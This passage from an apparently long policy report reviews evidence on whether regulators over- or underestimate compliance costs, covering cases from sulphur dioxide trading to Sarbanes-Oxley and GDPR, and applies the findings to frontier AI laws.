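Lopsided costs like those in Simpson's illustration would explain OMB's result but not Harrington and colleagues'. If a regulator always predicted the average in that illustration, about 61% of the predictions that missed by more than 25% would be too high. The share was 57% (16 of 28) in OMB's review and 82% (14 of 17) in the journal version of Harrington and colleagues' study. If the expected share were 61%, a share of at least 82% would occur by chance only about one time in 20. Real costs could be more lopsided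 than in the illustration, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the agencies in that sample did tend to overestimate costs.

Simpson's second criticism concerns the average ratio of predicted to measured cost, which is often well above one. Suppose a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal probability, so the unbiased prediction is 100. If the cost is 50, the ratio is 2, and if it is 150, the ratio is 0.67. The average is 1.33, which makes it look as if the regulator overestimates costs by a third. This is purely an effect of the arithmetic, because a low measured cost raises the ratio much more than a high one lowers it, and a measured cost close to zero makes the ratio enormous.

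The effect is large in real data. Simpson collected 18 pairs of predicted and measured total costs: six from the United States, one from Canada, three from Britain and the eight Dutch ones. The table shows what one would conclude from different summaries of these pairs.

| Summary of the 18 pairs | Result | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Average of predicted ÷ measured | 1.9 | Predictions almost twice too high |
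| The same without the lead rule | 1.4 | Predictions 40% too high |
| All predictions ÷ all measured costs | 1.2 | Predictions about 20% too high |
| Median of predicted ÷ measured | 1.1 | Predictions about 10% too high |
| Average of measured ÷ predicted | 1.1 | Predictions about 10% too low |

The first and last rows differ only in which cost is the numerator. Anyone who quotes an average ratio from studies like these should say whether it is predicted cost divided by measured cost or the reverse.

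Simpson used a regression to fit a straight line through the 18 pairs of predicted and measured costs. If predictions are unbiased, the line should pass through zero with a slope of 1, so that each extra dollar of predicted cost goes with an extra dollar of measured cost. The slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the line passed close enough to zero that the data are consistent with unbiased predictions.

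They are also consistent with a moderate bias. With a standard error of 0.084, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.13. At the lower end, measured costs would rise by only 77 cents for each predicted dollar. In the 2014 journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?*, Simpson warns against reading the result as strong support for unbiased predictions.

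The result also depends heavily on the Dutch figures, which account for 87% of the predicted costs in the sample. Recalculating from Simpson's table without them gives a slope of 0.48 for the other ten rules, which would be evidence of serious overestimation. But that slope depends mostly on one rule, OSHA's limit on vinyl chloride, and removing it as well brings the slope back up to 0.94. Because dropping one or two sources changes the result this much, the test can't show whether agencies are biased.

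The size of the errors is much clearer. Ratios of predicted to measured cost ranged from 0.2 to 11, and only half of the 18 predictions were accurate to within 25%. Simpson concludes that the real problem may be poor cost predictions, whether or not they are biased. If predictions for AI rules are equally unreliable, cutting them all by a standard percentage would correct few of the errors.

### Which rules researchers study

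The rules in these reviews are not a random sample. Researchers study a rule when they can find data on it, when it is well known or when it interests them. Economists like rules that let firms trade pollution permits or pay a charge, and these rules also produce prices that make costs easier to measure. Harrington and colleagues counted eight such rules among the 25 in the 1999 version of their study, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight.

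Removing these eight leaves 17 conventional rules. The agencies overestimated unit costs for five of them, underestimated unit costs for six and were accurate for six. They still overestimated total costs for eight rules and underestimated them for two, but five of those eight are the rules in the earlier table whose unit costs were estimated accurately or too low. For the other three, OSHA's rules on vinyl chloride, cotton dust and formaldehyde, the total was too high because each unit of protection cost less than predicted.

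The strongest historical pattern is that rules built on prices or permits cost less than expected. None of the AI laws discussed so far has a trading scheme. They require reports, tests and audits, so the pattern gives little support to the claim that their compliance costs are overstated.

A different kind of selection has the opposite effect. OMB pointed out that nobody can check the prediction for a rule that an agency never issued. If agencies drop rules whose predicted cost looks too high, the rules they do issue will include a disproportionate share of underestimates. Harrington and colleagues describe the same effect in public construction, where a planner who picks the option with the lowest estimated cost for each part of a project will tend to pick options whose cost was underestimated. Since the reviews still found more overestimates, agencies may have overestimated the cost of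 abandoned rules by even more, though there is no way to measure how much.

Most of the rules in these reviews limit a substance, an exposure or a product feature, while frontier AI laws mainly require companies to write plans, assess risks and report incidents. The most similar rule in Simpson's data is probably Britain's rule on preventing major industrial accidents, which cost about 2.7 times as much as predicted. One case is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the record on factory emissions applies to AI.

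### Reviews since 2012

Later work examined fewer rules more closely. EPA began with five case studies of the main drivers of compliance costs, such as the technology firms chose and the number of sites affected. It didn't try to produce a reliable measured cost. Several case studies suggested that the agency had overestimated costs, but EPA did not consider the evidence conclusive. It had trouble finding industry experts who had not worked on the rule themselves, and separating the cost of a rule from other changes in the industry. The final report, EPA (2014), covered four case studies and noted that scarce data had often limited them.

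Harrington's co-author Morgenstern summarised another set of case studies, covering 34 outcomes of 24 rules, in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018). The case studies showed a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, with many exceptions. The evidence on costs is thin because only two of the eight EPA rules in the set had a cost study after the fact.

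The most careful recent review is *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021). They accepted only peer-reviewed studies and found 28, covering 13 EPA rules. They could judge the EPA's predictions of total cost for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated two and been roughly right about the early years of the third, the sulphur dioxide programme. For unit cost, the agency had probably overestimated four rules and underestimated two, often only for some of the firms affected. Changes in market prices suggested underestimates for two more. They declined to draw a general conclusion about whether the EPA's predictions are too high or too low.

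They did find that for 10 of the 13 rules, at least some firms used a different method, or a different mix of methods, than the agency had expected. For example, the EPA expected car factories to install equipment that captures toxic fumes from their paint shops, but the factories in a later survey changed the paint instead. Wolverton, Ferris and Simon (2017), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Costs Associated with the 2004 Automobile and Light-Duty Truck…*, concluded that the agency had overestimated the cost mainly because it expected the wrong method. Its cost estimate for each method was about right.

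The result for paper mills is similar, but the range is wider. The EPA overestimated the equipment costs of a 1998 rule on air and water pollution from the mills by 30% to 100%, according to Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Cost Estimates of the Cluster Rule* (2014). They list cleaner technology, flexible ways to comply, and mill closures and mergers among the likely reasons. A mill that closes spends nothing on compliance, so part of the apparent saving is another quantity error. If the rule contributed to a closure, the loss would be an indirect cost that the comparison leaves out.

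Fraas and colleagues most often traced the errors to the baseline, which the EPA had misjudged for eight of the 13 rules. For six of the rules, the EPA had not allowed enough for new technology. Baselines for AI rules will probably be harder to get right than those for paper mills, because developers' spending and voluntary safety work both change within months.

Half of the 28 studies cover power stations, because American power companies already have to give the government detailed data on each plant. Fraas and colleagues recommend that when an agency issues a rule, it decide how it will measure the rule's cost and collect the data from then on. California's SB 53 does not require such data.

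## Why compliance often became cheaper after a rule passed

In the 1970s American officials estimated that a strict limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical that had contaminated cattle, would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit took effect, farmers found ways to meet it and destroyed only three cows. Harrington and colleagues cite the case in a footnote as an example of how simple an innovation can be.

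Forecasters usually estimate a rule's cost as if firms would keep using the methods they know. The consumer group Public Citizen calls this "static analysis" and blames it for many overestimates. Its *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) lists factors this approach leaves out, including experience, safer substitutes and technology developed because of the rule. Reviews have found several rules that cost more than predicted, so the group's claim that actual costs have rarely, if ever, reached the regulator's estimate is too strong. But each factor on its list has lowered the cost of some rule. Costs have also fallen for reasons unrelated to the rule.

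### Sulphur dioxide

In 1990 Congress capped total emissions of sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. The law gave power companies a permit for each ton under the cap and let them trade permits or save them for later years. It covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000.

The gap between industry's early figure of $1,500 a ton and the later price of permits made this the best-known overestimate in environmental policy. *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (Smith, Platt and Ellerman, 1998) calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges" because the permit price measures something different from industry's cost figure. The table adds fairer comparisons from that paper and from studies that Harrington and colleagues cite.

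| What is compared | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's early figure and the permit price in 1997 | $1,500 a ton | About $100 a ton |
| Forecast and actual permit price | $250 a ton | About $125 a ton |
| Average cost once the full cap applied | $225–500 a ton | $185–220 a ton (revised forecast) |
| Total cost in 1995 | $450–860 million | $726–832 million |
| Total cost in 2010 | $1.6–5.3 billion | $1.0–1.8 billion (revised forecasts) |

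The total cost for 1995 was within the forecast range. The savings were in the later, stricter phase, for which the revised forecasts were mostly well below the original ones, though still far more than a fifteenth of them.

Permit prices were a poor guide to cost because companies could save permits until the cap tightened. The price therefore depended on what cutting emissions would cost years later, discounted to the present. *SO2 Allowance Trading*, a study of the programme's early years, attributes the low prices mainly to this discounting, because companies had postponed the most expensive investments. One forecast put the cost of cutting the last ton in 2010 at $291. At a discount rate of 7% a year, that was worth about $121 in 1997, close to the price of a permit.

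Prices later moved for other reasons. They passed $1,200 in 2005, after the government announced a much tighter limit and after hurricanes and damaged railway tracks disrupted fuel supplies (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). By 2012, when court decisions and new rules had nearly ended trading between states, a permit cost 56 cents. Whether industry's $1,500 figure looks nearly correct or far too high therefore depends on the year chosen for comparison.

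Better equipment produced part of the real saving. Forecasters expected scrubbers, the devices that clean a power station's exhaust, to remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur dioxide and to work about 85% of the time. They actually removed about 95% and ran more than 95% of the time, so the share removed over a year was about 90% instead of the expected 70%. If a scrubber's yearly cost stayed the same, each ton removed cost 20% to 25% less.

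Power stations also learned to burn much more low-sulphur coal. After trials and minor modifications, some older boilers could burn a blend with 40% low-sulphur coal, although engineers had thought the limit was 5%. If low-sulphur coal contains a quarter as much sulphur as the coal it replaces, a 40% blend cuts sulphur emissions by 30%, compared with about 4% for a 5% blend.

Low-sulphur coal had become cheaper for a reason unrelated to acid rain. The cheapest came from Wyoming and Montana, far from the power stations that needed it. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own rates, and the cost of shipping this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions at the power stations the acid rain programme would cover were already falling before it began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and the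 rest to the programme.

In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) estimated how fuel prices and technical progress each affected power stations' costs. Over the decade before 1995, technical progress lowered the cost of cutting one more ton by almost $50 and cheaper fuel lowered it by about $200, so fuel prices accounted for about four-fifths of the fall. The paper adds that the trading scheme may itself have pushed fuel prices down, in which case the scheme was responsible for more of the fall.

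Trading saves money because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. Suppose one plant can remove a ton for $100 and another would have to pay $400. If the first removes an extra ton and sells its spare permit to the second for $250, each is $150 better off and total emissions are the same.

Carlson and colleagues estimated that, under the full cap, ideal trading would save $784 million a year compared with requiring the same emission rate at every plant, and almost $1.6 billion compared with requiring scrubbers. Their figures imply that compliance with ideal trading would cost about $1.0 billion a year. But in 1995 and 1996 companies spent about $300 million a year more than the cheapest possible plan would have cost, so they missed most of the gains from trading. Costs were still low because the law let each plant switch to cheap coal, which a uniform emission rate would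 also have allowed but compulsory scrubbers would not.

### Substitutes and new processes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, foam and solvents until governments agreed to phase them out because they destroy the ozone layer. In 1986, 16 months before countries signed the treaty, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated what a phase-out would cost. Nobody could then make the chemical HFC-134a commercially, and RAND did not expect it to replace the CFC used in refrigeration. Since 1991, most new American cars have had air conditioners that use HFC-134a.

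Harrington and colleagues take this history from the economist James Hammitt, who found that RAND had overestimated the total cost. RAND's estimate was about right for CFC-113, a solvent. Companies mostly switched to other solvents or changed their production to need less, and relied less on new compounds. The unexpected chemicals lowered costs where they could directly replace the old ones.

DuPont owned patents on several promising substitutes, so it could expect to gain customers from the phase-out. A rule that bans a product creates a market for its replacement, and a company that expects to sell the replacement has a reason to develop it quickly.

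The dispute over vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, was even sharper. In 1974 OSHA cut the permitted level in factory air from 500 parts per million to 1. Industry called this infeasible, and OSHA's own consultant agreed, estimating the cost at about $1 billion. Actual spending was $228 million to $278 million, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The main industries complied fully within 18 months.

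Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a "stripping" process that improved the production of PVC resin and reduced workers' exposure to the gas. Stripping cannot explain the whole saving, because the consultant had foreseen most of the other measures, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating the work. The $1 billion estimate also included the cost of replacing lost capacity, but the industry lost little capacity.

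Sometimes a cheaper way to comply was already on sale. When OSHA limited formaldehyde in 1987, it assumed that metal foundries would install ventilation and enclosures for $11.4 million a year. Foundries that did install ventilation often paid much more than OSHA had expected, but most bought low-formaldehyde resins instead, and the industry spent about $6 million.

### Cotton dust and the cost of modernising early

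In 1978, OSHA set a limit on cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. Its final forecast of the annual compliance cost was $280 million, but the measured cost was $83 million (both in 1982 dollars). The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the difference mainly to foreign competition, which pushed textile companies to rebuild or replace their old machines. The new machines ran faster, needed less labour and floor space, and also produced less dust.

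OSHA had largely foreseen in its analysis that companies might modernise, but it based its cost estimate mainly on the more cautious assumption that they would add enclosures and ventilation to existing machines. Companies did not save money by ignoring the rule, since serious lung disease fell from 20% of the textile workforce to about 1%.

The compliance cost of the new machinery depends on what the mills would have done without the rule. Suppose a mill would have bought a $1 million machine in three years, but the rule makes it buy now. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting would have reduced the cost to about $751,000 in today's money, so the rule costs the mill about $249,000, less whatever the machine saves in those three years. If the mill was going to buy the machine this year anyway, the rule costs it nothing.

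### The technology that never arrived for lead smelters

OSHA also relied on future technology when it cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978. Most people involved agreed that smelters recycling old batteries could reach 100 with ordinary improvements. To reach 50, OSHA expected companies to rebuild their plants over five years and adopt new methods. These were a smelting process developed by the company Bergsoe and hydrometallurgy, which extracts metal with liquid chemicals instead of a furnace.

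The only American smelter to use the Bergsoe process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and hydrometallurgy was still "on the horizon" in 1994. By then, most plants had not met even the old limit, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought they would need decades to reach the new one. Companies relied on protective gear instead.

OSHA set limits on lead and vinyl chloride that existing plants could not meet, expecting technology to catch up. It did for vinyl chloride but not for lead. Lead smelters were mature businesses that could not easily raise their prices, and the price of lead collapsed after 1979, just when they needed money to rebuild. OSHA also enforced the lead requirement weakly. The courts did not catch OSHA's mistake because they had accepted its case that the lead limit was feasible.

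### Did the rules cause the innovation?

Induced innovation is the development of new or cheaper methods because a rule has made them worth having. Learning by doing is the fall in cost as suppliers and users repeat a task. Economists often model it as a fixed percentage drop in cost each time the cumulative number of units doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 10% and the first unit costs $10 million, the eighth costs about $7.3 million and the 64th about $5.3 million.

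A rule can cause learning by making firms buy equipment that few would have bought otherwise. Equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from power-station exhaust became much cheaper as companies installed more of it. But learning may come too late to help the firms that comply first. After OSHA limited ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments, most hospitals adapted their old sterilisers well before manufacturers built better controls into new ones.

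Fraas and colleagues note that forecasters can reasonably expect costs to fall after a rule takes effect, but do not know how fast. If the first unit costs $10 million and the cost per unit falls 5% with each doubling of cumulative output, the 64th unit will cost $7.4 million. A forecaster who assumes a 10% fall will estimate $5.3 million.

A fall in costs after a rule passes does not prove that the rule caused it. To find out, economists look at trends before the rule, compare firms it covers with firms it does not, or check whether inventors changed direction when it took effect. Firms often start inventing while a law is still under discussion, which complicates all three methods. Progress from that period looks like an earlier trend, although the coming law may have caused it.

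Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used data from individual power stations to study the effects of scrubber patents. Before permit trading began, rules required new plants to install scrubbers. Patents from that period made scrubbers cheaper to run, but Popp found little evidence that they improved pollution removal. Patents from the 1990s did improve removal, so although the number of patents peaked before trading began, this may not mean that trading discouraged invention.

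The incentives explain the difference. A plant that must have a scrubber gains by running it cheaply but gains nothing by removing more than the law requires. Under trading, each extra ton a plant removes frees a permit it can sell, so removing 10,000 extra tons a year earns $1.5 million at $150 a permit. The design of the rule therefore influenced which costs fell.

Harrington and colleagues point out that technical progress should lower the cost of public works as well as compliance, yet governments are notorious for underestimating what stadiums, motorways and weapons will cost. Part of the explanation is that an agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead and so prefer a low estimate, while companies facing a rule prefer a high one. Some of the savings that people credit to innovation may instead come from how regulators make forecasts.

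### The Porter hypothesis

In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Harvard Business School professor Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that pay back some or all of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more. Pollution is often a sign of waste, which managers may not have noticed if they never had to look for it.

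In a reply published the same year, *Tightening Environmental Standards*, the economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney asked why firms would need a rule to make them do something profitable. Suppose a cleaner process costs $5 million to develop and saves $3 million in energy. No firm will develop it voluntarily, because it would lose $2 million. But if a rule makes a firm choose between developing the process and buying $4 million of equipment, developing the process is the better choice. Innovation has halved the cost of the rule from $4 million to $2 million, but the firm is still worse off than it would be without the rule.

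They accepted that some firms overlook savings, but thought this too rare to matter much for the economy as a whole. Government survey data suggested that American companies recovered less than 2% of their pollution control spending through such savings.

Advocates of regulation usually cite individual successes. Pew Charitable Trusts' fact sheet *Government Regulation* reports that the Canadian company Northern Telecom spent $1 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs and saved $4 million on waste disposal and CFC purchases. This is weaker support for Porter than it appears. The phase-out raised the price of CFCs, so part of the saving existed only because of the rule, and a company that lost money on the change would be unlikely to appear in such a fact sheet.

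Later research tested separate versions of Porter's idea. Evidence supports the weakest version, that rules cause some innovation, although the effects are modest. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer's *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997) found that American industries whose compliance spending rose by 1% later raised their research spending by about 0.15%, with no clear increase in patents overall. Smita Brunnermeier and Mark Cohen's *Determinants of Environmental Innovation in US Manufacturing Industries* (2003) found about 0.04% more environmental patents for each extra $1 million an industry spent on pollution control.

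There is less evidence for the strongest version of this claim, that innovation more than pays for the rule. In *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation, and Plant-Level Productivity*, Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian (1995) compared factories in three industries. Each extra dollar spent on pollution control was associated with $1.74 in lost productivity at paper mills, $1.35 at oil refineries and $3.28 at steel mills. Older, less efficient factories may need more pollution control, which would exaggerate these figures. When Gray and Shadbegian followed the same factories over time, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

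Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven countries. Factories under stricter rules did more environmental research, and that research improved business results, but not enough to offset the direct cost of the rules. Innovation is therefore a good reason to lower a forecast of compliance costs, but not to zero.

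### The timing problem

Some costs fell because industry's protests had delayed the rule. In the usual sequence, as Harrington and colleagues describe it, a regulator proposes a rule, the industry predicts bankruptcies, and the regulator postpones the rule and perhaps weakens it. By the time it takes effect, firms have found cheaper ways to comply, and the rule's supporters cite the original prediction as a false alarm. If the rule had taken effect at once, the cost might have been close to the prediction.

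American carmakers followed part of this sequence in the 1970s. They first estimated that the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust, would cost $860 a vehicle, while a 1972 National Academy of Sciences report estimated $288. According to a Pew Charitable Trusts fact sheet, General Motors and Ford sued to postpone the 1975 deadline and used the extra time to improve the converter. The fact sheet presents the case as an industry exaggeration, but carmakers had also complained that the deadline was too short, and their use of the extra time suggests that the complaint had some merit.

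Compliance can also cost more than forecast, as the history of CFCs shows. In 1988, after two years of intense research into substitutes, the EPA forecast a lower cost than RAND had, but this time the forecast was too low. Governments had brought the phase-out forward, and Hammitt thinks the forecast was wrong partly because companies had to make cuts before the cheapest new technologies were ready.

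Delaying a rule does not always make compliance cheaper. The American programme for inspecting vehicle exhausts started long after its 1992 deadline, and the cost per vehicle was still slightly higher than predicted. Delay also allows harm that compliance budgets don't include. If a rule would cost firms $100 million today or $60 million in two years, and would prevent $50 million of harm each year, waiting two years would save firms $40 million but cost the public $100 million.

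A fair test must therefore use a forecast for the date the rule actually took effect. This already matters for the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems, because the 2021 forecast gives costs for 2025 but the rules will not start before December 2027. If the measured cost in 2028 is half the forecast, some of the difference may come from the extra time, so supporters could not fairly use it to show that the rules would have been cheap on the original schedule.

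### What the successes had in common

When a rule passed, a cheaper method was usually available or close to it. Power stations could buy low-sulphur coal, foundries could buy low-formaldehyde resins and textile companies could buy modern machines. HFC-134a was not yet in commercial production, but it could do the same job as the CFC it replaced. Lead smelters, by contrast, had one unproven process and another that was still mostly hypothetical.

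Firms were also free to use whichever method was cheaper. Harrington and colleagues stress the value of flexibility over when, where and how to cut pollution, and over who makes the cuts. They add that this flexibility makes costs harder to forecast, because nobody knows in advance what firms will choose. So a forecast for a flexible rule is more likely to miss a saving.

Companies are unlikely to adopt a method that a rule allows if the conditions for using it are too expensive. In 1988 OSHA allowed American factories to use metal presses that start automatically when a sensor detects that the worker's hands are clear. European factories already used them safely and had become more productive. OSHA expected savings of $182 million a year for costs of $49 million to $77 million. By 1994 hardly any factory had adopted the presses, largely because an outside organisation had to certify each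 one periodically. Illinois's audits of AI developers could similarly discourage developers from inventing cheaper tests if auditors accept only familiar ones.

The successful rules also set measurable targets, such as tons of sulphur dioxide or parts per million of vinyl chloride. A company selling a new process could prove that the process met the limit, and a factory could switch to it without arguing about whether workers were still safe. The lead rule had a measurable target too, so having one is not sufficient. But without one, a regulator cannot easily tell whether a company that spends less is still providing the same protection. California's SB 53 has no such target, so if a developer halves its testing budget, its published framework may not show whether it found a better test or is simply testing less.

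## Rules that cost more than predicted

Reviews of past rules found that cost estimates were too low less often than they were too high, but some were far too low. One of the largest underestimates was for an American law that requires companies to document their own safeguards, as the new state laws on frontier AI do. It also requires many of them to pay an outside auditor to check the result, as Illinois will require from 2028.

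### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year and publish the result, and requires the company's auditor to give its own opinion. Internal controls are routines that protect a company's accounts from errors and theft, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment.

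In June 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, predicted that the managers' part of the rule would cost $1.24 billion a year, or about $91,000 per company. It assumed that each company would need roughly 400 hours a year, at $200 an hour for staff and $300 for outside professionals, and that the work would shrink by 75% after the first year. If $91,000 is an average over three years, the first year alone would cost about $182,000. The SEC left out the auditor's fee because a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would decide how auditors did the work. It also did not estimate indirect costs, such as companies staying off the stock market to avoid the rule.

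Early in 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, asked 217 companies what they had spent to comply with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The average was $4.36 million, according to Accounting Today: $1.34 million for the companies' own staff, $1.72 million for consultants, software and other suppliers, and $1.30 million for auditors. Companies had underestimated this cost in the association's earlier surveys, predicting $1.93 million in January 2004 and $3.14 million that July.

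The reported average is 48 times the SEC's $91,000, but the two figures are not comparable. If we exclude auditors' fees from the reported average and compare it with the implied first-year forecast of $182,000, the ratio falls to 17. The surveyed companies were also unusually large. Their revenue averaged $5 billion, so they spent less than 0.1% of revenue on Section 404. The SEC's average covered more than 13,000 companies, many of them very small.

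SEC (2009), a survey of finance executives by the regulator's economists, offers a closer comparison. Some companies, mostly small, had to do only the managers' assessment, the part whose cost the SEC had forecast. Their median cost was $111,000 before the regulators relaxed the rules in 2007 and $162,000 afterwards, and the averages were $425,000 and $336,000. For companies with revenue below $100 million, the SEC had forecast about 100 hours of work, or $22,500 at its rates. If the median company was about that size, it paid five to seven times the forecast. The forecast was therefore several times too low, though probably not 48 times.

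### How the cost of Section 404 fell

| Fiscal year | Average cost of Section 404 | Companies in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $4.36 million | 217 |
| 2005 | $3.8 million | 238 |
| 2006 | $2.9 million | 172 |
| 2007 | $1.7 million | 168 |

All four figures come from the finance managers' association, Financial Executives International. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006) reports the 2005 figure, and the association's *FEI Survey* and *FEI Survey* (2008) report those for 2006 and 2007. The cost fell by a third before regulators changed anything, probably because a company has to describe its controls from scratch only once. Part of the last drop may be due to a change in the sample, since the surveyed companies' average revenue fell from $6.8 billion to $4.7 billion between the last two surveys.

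In the summer of 2007 the SEC told managers to concentrate on the controls whose failure would do the most damage to the accounts. The PCAOB replaced its 2004 audit standard with one that let auditors do less testing at smaller companies, skip unnecessary procedures and rely on work the company had already done. Among companies subject to both parts of Section 404, the average compliance cost fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, and they expected it to fall to $2.03 million the following year.

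Experience could explain some of that fall, so companies in their first year of audits are a better test of the new standard. A study by William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson, which the SEC cites, found that audit fees rose by 114%, 100% and 91% for companies that started in 2004, 2005 and 2006, but by 54% for those that started in 2007, under the new standard. Auditors had more experience by then, but the sudden drop suggests that the old standard caused much of the expense. In the SEC's survey, however, the total first-year cost did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

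Most of the difference between the SEC's $2.33 million and the association's $1.7 million may come from the wage. The SEC valued staff time at $121 an hour, while the association used $50. If half of the SEC's figure is staff time, using the $50 rate would reduce it to about $1.65 million. At the SEC's rate, the association's first-year average would have been $6.3 million.

The baseline is disputed too. American law had required listed companies to keep adequate controls since 1977, so some spent money in 2004 on repairs they should have made years earlier. The SEC's economists call this "deferred maintenance". The repairs count as a cost of Section 404, and the better controls as a benefit, if the baseline is what companies would actually have done without it, but not if the baseline is full compliance with the old law.

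Costs also came down because Congress narrowed the rule. In 2010 it exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's opinion, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditor, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when companies outgrew the exemption. Its sample of 96 companies may not be typical.

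Harvard law professor John Coates, a former general counsel of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025) that people often overestimate the cost of disclosure laws and that the cost generally falls, often dramatically. He added that audit fees stayed nearly flat after inflation from 2012 to 2021. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of 120 papers, also found that costs declined, though they were substantial and weighed most on smaller companies. Section 404 supports the claim that costs fall over time, but the official forecast was too low. In 2008 the median company subject to both parts of Section 404 still paid about $1 million, including the audit.

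### The GDPR

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. The European Commission proposed it in 2012 and predicted that it would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, because they would deal with one law instead of a different one in each country. Britain's Ministry of Justice assessed the same proposal that year and expected it to cost Britain a net £100 million to £360 million a year.

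Researchers have since measured effects that the Commission's figure did not cover. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Their economic model suggests that, in the long run, the law reduces both app use and the value people get from apps by about a third. That estimate depends mostly on the drop in new apps. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, so halving the number released also removes some that would have succeeded.

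The study's weakness is that it had no separate group of apps unaffected by the law, because Google's store serves the whole world. It mainly compares the periods before and after, so any other change to the store in 2018 could have contributed.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Mert Demirer and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison group. It used seven years of records from a large cloud computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms came to store 26% less data and do 15% less processing, as one would expect if data had become 20% more expensive. Firms' total costs rose by much less, since data is only one of their expenses.

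*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found from company accounts that companies selling to Europeans lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales relative to less exposed companies. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average percentage, while the largest were hardly affected.

None of these papers puts a value on privacy. If a firm deletes personal data it never needed, the cloud study records a loss of data, even though the law was meant to bring about such deletions. An app that closed because it depended on harvesting its users' contacts counts as a lost app. Some people clearly wanted the protection. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that after the GDPR gave people a way to refuse tracking, a company that tracked visitors to travel websites could observe 12.5% fewer of them.

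These studies don't measure the paperwork that the €2.3 billion figure was meant to describe, so they don't refute it. They show that a paperwork forecast can be favorable to business while larger losses occur in products, data and profits.

### Nuclear power stations

Cost overruns at American nuclear power plants were far larger in dollar terms than those of any rule discussed so far. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), by the Congressional Budget Office, gives government figures for 75 plants started between 1966 and 1977. Excluding interest, the average plant cost about three times its estimate. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice as much as expected, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost almost four times as much.

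These were budgets for whole plants, not forecasts of what safety rules would cost, so the dispute is about how much of the overrun was due to regulation. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulators for most of it, arguing that "regulatory ratcheting", in which requirements tighten and never loosen, had quadrupled the cost of a plant after inflation. During the 1970s, the steel needed for a plant of a given output rose by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. New requirements also applied to plants that were half built, so crews had to redo finished work while the owners paid interest.

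A 27% to 50% increase in materials cannot by itself have quadrupled the cost. The rest came from labour, delay and rework, and only part of that was due to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the shell that holds in radiation, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase.

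Supervision costs are partly regulatory costs, though, because supervisors spend much of their time checking and recording work for the regulator. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the economist Charles Komanoff argued that regulators tightened the rules partly because the number of reactors was growing, so each had to be safer to keep the total risk from rising. On that view, some of the extra cost came from having more reactors.

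*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose more slowly in several other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, which built similar designs repeatedly. This also weakens the idea that strict safety must make plants ever more expensive. The evidence supports the view that American regulation, especially changes made during construction, contributed heavily to rising costs, but not Cohen's claim that it explains nearly all of the increase.

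### Smaller cases

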